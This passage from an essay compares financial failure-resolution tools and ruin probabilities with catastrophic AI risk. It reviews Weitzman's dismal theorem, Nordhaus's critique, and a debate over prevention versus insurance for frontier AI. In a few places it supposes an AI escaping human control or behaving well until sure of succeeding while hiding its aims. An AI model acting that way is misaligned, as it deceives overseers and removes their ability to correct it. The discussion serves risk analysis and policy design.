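| Sale | Another bank takes over the business | The buyer |
| Bridge bank | A company under the Bank of England's control runs the business for a while | The Bank of England, then a buyer |
| Recapitalisation payment | A levy pays for new capital | The other banks, with the Treasury behind them |
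| Central-bank loan | The bank gets cash to pay people who withdraw | The central bank and the state behind it |
| Public ownership | The government takes over as a last resort | Taxpayers |

A central-bank loan relieves a bank's shortage of cash but doesn't cover its losses. If the bank whose debts exceed its assets by £2 million borrows £20 million, it has £110 million of assets and £112 million of debts, so the gap is still £2 million. A central bank can always create more of its own currency, which makes it a very reliable lender. But new money is useful only while people are still producing things to buy with it.

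Authorities can also move insurance policies to a healthy company. An EU law modelled on the bank rules will apply to insurers from 30 January 2027, according to Lexgo's *EU has adopted the Insurance Recovery and Resolution Directive (IRRD)* (2025). The tools EIOPA lists include a sale to another company and solvent run-off, in which the insurer stops selling policies but keeps paying claims on existing ones.

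### When nobody is outside

A larger failure needs a rescuer with more resources. Other banks can absorb a small bank, a government can rescue its largest banks or an insurer like AIG, and other countries can rescue a government, as they did with Ireland in 2010. Human extinction would leave nobody to carry out a rescue. A permanent loss of human control over AI might leave billions of people alive, but by definition none of them could take control back.

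Even a very bad disaster falls short of ruin if the survivors can recover. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be among the worst events in history, but the survivors could still treat the sick, rebuild institutions and change the rules.

Compensation also fails when the victim doesn't survive to receive it. Insurance money can replace a stolen car, but a life insurer pays the family and not the person who died. People do accept money for small risks of death. A worker might take an extra $1,000 a year for a job with an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of a fatal accident, which works out at $10 million per expected death, but the same worker wouldn't agree to be killed tomorrow for that amount.

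A regulator also has far less evidence about the risk of ruin for a civilisation than for firms. If the true failure rate of Europe's roughly 3,900 insurers were 1% a year instead of 0.5%, about 39 would fail in a typical year instead of 20, and supervisors would soon notice. There is only one civilisation. Its chance of surviving 50 years is 61% if the annual risk of ruin is 1%, and 95% if the risk is 0.1%, so 50 years of survival are weak evidence about which rate is right. The record will also always show survival, however large the risk was, because only survivors can examine it.

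Finance has improved largely by learning from its failures. Insurers bought catastrophe models after Hurricane Andrew, and regulators tightened collateral rules after AIG. The Bank of England recently updated its guide to bail-ins with lessons from the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse. If the first irreversible AI catastrophe ruins civilisation, nobody will be able to use its lessons.

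Consent is another difference, though partly one of degree. The Bank of England argues that a bank's shareholders and creditors should bear its losses because they profit when it does well. They also chose to invest. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill own no shares in a developer and have no say in what it builds, and future generations can't agree to anything. Banking crises also hurt bystanders, such as workers who lose their jobs, but these people can find other work and vote for new rules afterwards.

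### What a small annual risk adds up to

If the chance of ruin is *p* every year, the chance of ruin within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Annual chance of ruin | Within 10 years | Within a century | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If each insurer had the 0.5% annual chance of failure that the EU standard allows, about 1,500 of today's 3,900 insurers would fail within a century. That is tolerable as long as the failures are spread out, because new insurers replace the old ones and most customers lose little. For civilisation, the same annual rate means a 39% chance of losing everything within a century.

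The European Commission set insurers' permitted annual chance of failure at 0.5% by balancing policyholders' safety against insurers' costs, and a larger loss justifies spending more on safety. If an insurer's failure would cost society €500 million, cutting its annual chance of failure from 0.5% to 0.1% is worth €2 million a year. If the extra capital costs more than that, the stricter standard does more harm than good. If the loss of civilisation counts as only ten years of world output, or very roughly $1,200 trillion, the same cut would be worth $4.8 trillion a year.

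A limit for each developer can also understate the total risk. If five developers each have an independent 0.1% annual chance of causing ruin, civilisation faces an annual risk of about 0.5%. But the risk may be temporary. If it is 0.5% a year for 20 years and then disappears because people have learned to build AI safely, the total is 9.5%, the same as a century at 0.1% a year. A target therefore needs to cover all developers together and state how long the danger is expected to last.

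### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists' debate about how much to spend on avoiding ruin has mainly concerned climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) derived what he called the dismal theorem, which holds that the expected loss from an uncertain catastrophe can be infinite.

Suppose economists want to predict how much people will be able to consume in 200 years. They assume that the logarithm of consumption follows a normal distribution, which has thin tails, but they have to estimate its standard deviation from past data. Allowing for error in that estimate turns the normal distribution into Student's *t* distribution, whose tails follow a power law. More data make the tails thinner, but no finite amount makes them as thin as the normal distribution's.

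Weitzman combined this with the idea that extra income matters more to the poor. In his formula, the value of one more unit of consumption is 1/*C*^η, where *C* is consumption and η measures how much people dislike risk. With η = 2, a person whose consumption halves values an extra unit four times as much. The uncertainty is about the logarithm of consumption, so this value rises exponentially further into the tail, while the probability falls only as a power. The average value is therefore infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that people today should give up almost everything they have to guarantee their descendants one extra unit of consumption. The Pareto insurer in ruin theory has no adjustment coefficient for the same reason, since an exponentially growing quantity has an infinite average when probabilities fall only as a power.

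Weitzman removed the infinity by assuming that consumption can't fall below a level at which people die, and he linked that level to λ, a measure of how much a society values its own survival. If λ is 100, people would give up about 1% of their consumption to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of ruin. Studies find that individuals would give up roughly the same share to remove an equal chance of their own death. Weitzman thought that λ should be much higher for a civilisation, but he couldn't say how much higher.

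With η = 2, his formulas imply that a society would give up a fraction *q*λ/(1 + *q*λ) of its consumption to remove a one-off chance *q* of ruin.

| λ | To remove a 0.5% chance | To remove a 0.1% chance | To remove a 0.01% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 50% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 91% | 50% |

Weitzman gave the 83% figure as an example. The answer is no longer infinite, but it depends heavily on λ, which nobody knows how to measure.

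### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied that the dismal theorem needs special conditions. He concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that these conditions fail in a wide range of cases, and he examined them in more detail in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

One condition is that the harm from falling consumption has no limit. Nordhaus imagined spending $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might wipe out humanity. Under Weitzman's original formula, society should spend the money even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus thought it more realistic to treat extinction as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

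An infinite expected loss also requires a heavy enough tail. Nordhaus looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half in about 1% of cases, but the tail wasn't heavy enough unless η was around 4, twice the value Weitzman used.

However, we can learn little about extinction from these data. Nordhaus chose them partly because they show how societies respond to extreme stress, including through foreign trade and aid. Even Liberia, which had the worst falls in the sample, had neighbours, trading partners and donors. Since every country in the sample had outside help, the data can't show how bad things would get without it.

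Nordhaus's most useful objection is that the theorem leaves out policy. If a policy could not make the worst outcomes less likely, those outcomes would have no bearing on whether it was worth adopting. A regulator needs to know how much a safety measure reduces the chance of ruin, as well as how large that chance is.

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman had already answered Nordhaus's first paper. He wrote that he cared much more about the basic ideas than about the mathematics he had used to express them. He also pointed out that Nordhaus used the same kind of utility function in his own climate models, so if that function gives absurd answers in extreme cases, those models aren't reliable there either.

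To set a target, Nordhaus would compare the cost of each measure with the risk it removes, including the tail. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), he found no universal rule for when such a comparison is valid. Weitzman expected the result of the comparison to depend on guesses about λ and the tail, so he put the burden of proof on anyone who leaves the tail out. He favoured more caution than standard models recommend, but admitted he didn't know how much more.

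For AI, the argument about infinity probably matters less than it seems. Extinction limits the loss, and the table shows that finite values are enough to make a 0.5% chance look intolerable. Even at λ = 100, people would give up a third of their consumption to remove that risk.

But the same table would justify huge spending on any danger to which somebody assigns a 0.5% chance. Weitzman asked whether his principle would "freeze all progress if taken too literally", and noted that proposed solutions carry tail risks too. Slowing AI down could delay new medicines or defences against other catastrophes. A regulator therefore has to ask for evidence about each probability, even if the evidence is poor, and compare the risks of acting with the risks of waiting.

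Weitzman and Nordhaus both mentioned AI in passing. Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen possible disasters comparable to climate change, though climate change worried him more than the others. Nordhaus gave "robotic enslavement" as a reason to pay attention to tail events.

### Where the comparison with finance still works

Most harm from AI falls far short of ruin. Trout and colleagues describe how the worst incidents have grown from chatbots inventing refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Courts and insurers can deal with harms like these, even if money is poor compensation for a death. The methods for pricing risk and limiting exposure apply to them much as they do to other accidents.

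Smaller incidents may also give warning of larger ones. If a regulator knew that one in 1,000 serious losses of control over an AI system would end in catastrophe, five such incidents a year would imply an annual risk of about 0.5%. Nobody knows the real ratio, and it could change as models become more capable. An AI system that behaved well until it was sure of succeeding would produce no smaller incidents first. Still, a rise from five incidents a year to 50 would be alarming whatever the ratio, which is one reason to charge developers extra for near misses.

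An AI model's dangerous abilities can serve as a warning before any incident occurs. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Trout and colleagues report that experts expect future models to gain other dangerous abilities, for example in synthetic biology. Developers can test for such abilities before release, but a bank can't cause a crash to measure how much it would lose.

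Many lessons from finance also do not depend on compensation. German banks underestimated risk when a lower estimate let them hold less capital. Other banks moved assets into conduits that the rules hardly covered, and JPMorgan's London office adopted a faulty model that brought it back under its risk limit. In each case people responded to incentives, and AI developers face similar incentives whether a failure could cost a billion dollars or cause human extinction.

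### Prevention or finance?

Thomas argues that harms which are "irreversible and largely uncompensable" call for prevention, such as tests before release and ways to shut a system down quickly. A court that investigates afterwards may be too late. Thomas also doubts that insurers can handle real catastrophes. The $500 million of private cover for a nuclear plant is less than the $750 million to $2 billion that a single airliner carries. Cybersecurity insurers recently reduced their customers' risk, but mostly by getting them to adopt old precautions such as prompt software updates. Thomas thinks regulators of frontier AI need to find the best practices, which is harder than eliminating the worst ones.

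Trout replies, in effect, that insurance is partly preventive, because an insurer can inspect a developer, refuse to cover it or lobby for stricter laws before any accident happens. This argument is strongest for accidents that an insurer would survive. An insurer has no financial reason to prevent losses beyond what it would have to pay, so it will help to prevent extinction mainly where the same precautions also prevent smaller accidents. Better security against model theft probably helps to prevent both, but research on whether a model is hiding its aims might help only against extinction, if the model would cause no trouble until it was too late to stop it.

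Thomas doesn't reject finance either, since the proposal for an industry regulator comes from the rules for American stockbrokers. The disagreement is about whether a developer should be able to pay for the right to take a risk. That is sensible for an insurer, because a company with enough capital can take on more hurricane risk without leaving its customers worse off. But no payment could make up for the loss of everyone else's future, so somebody must have the power to refuse permission for that risk.
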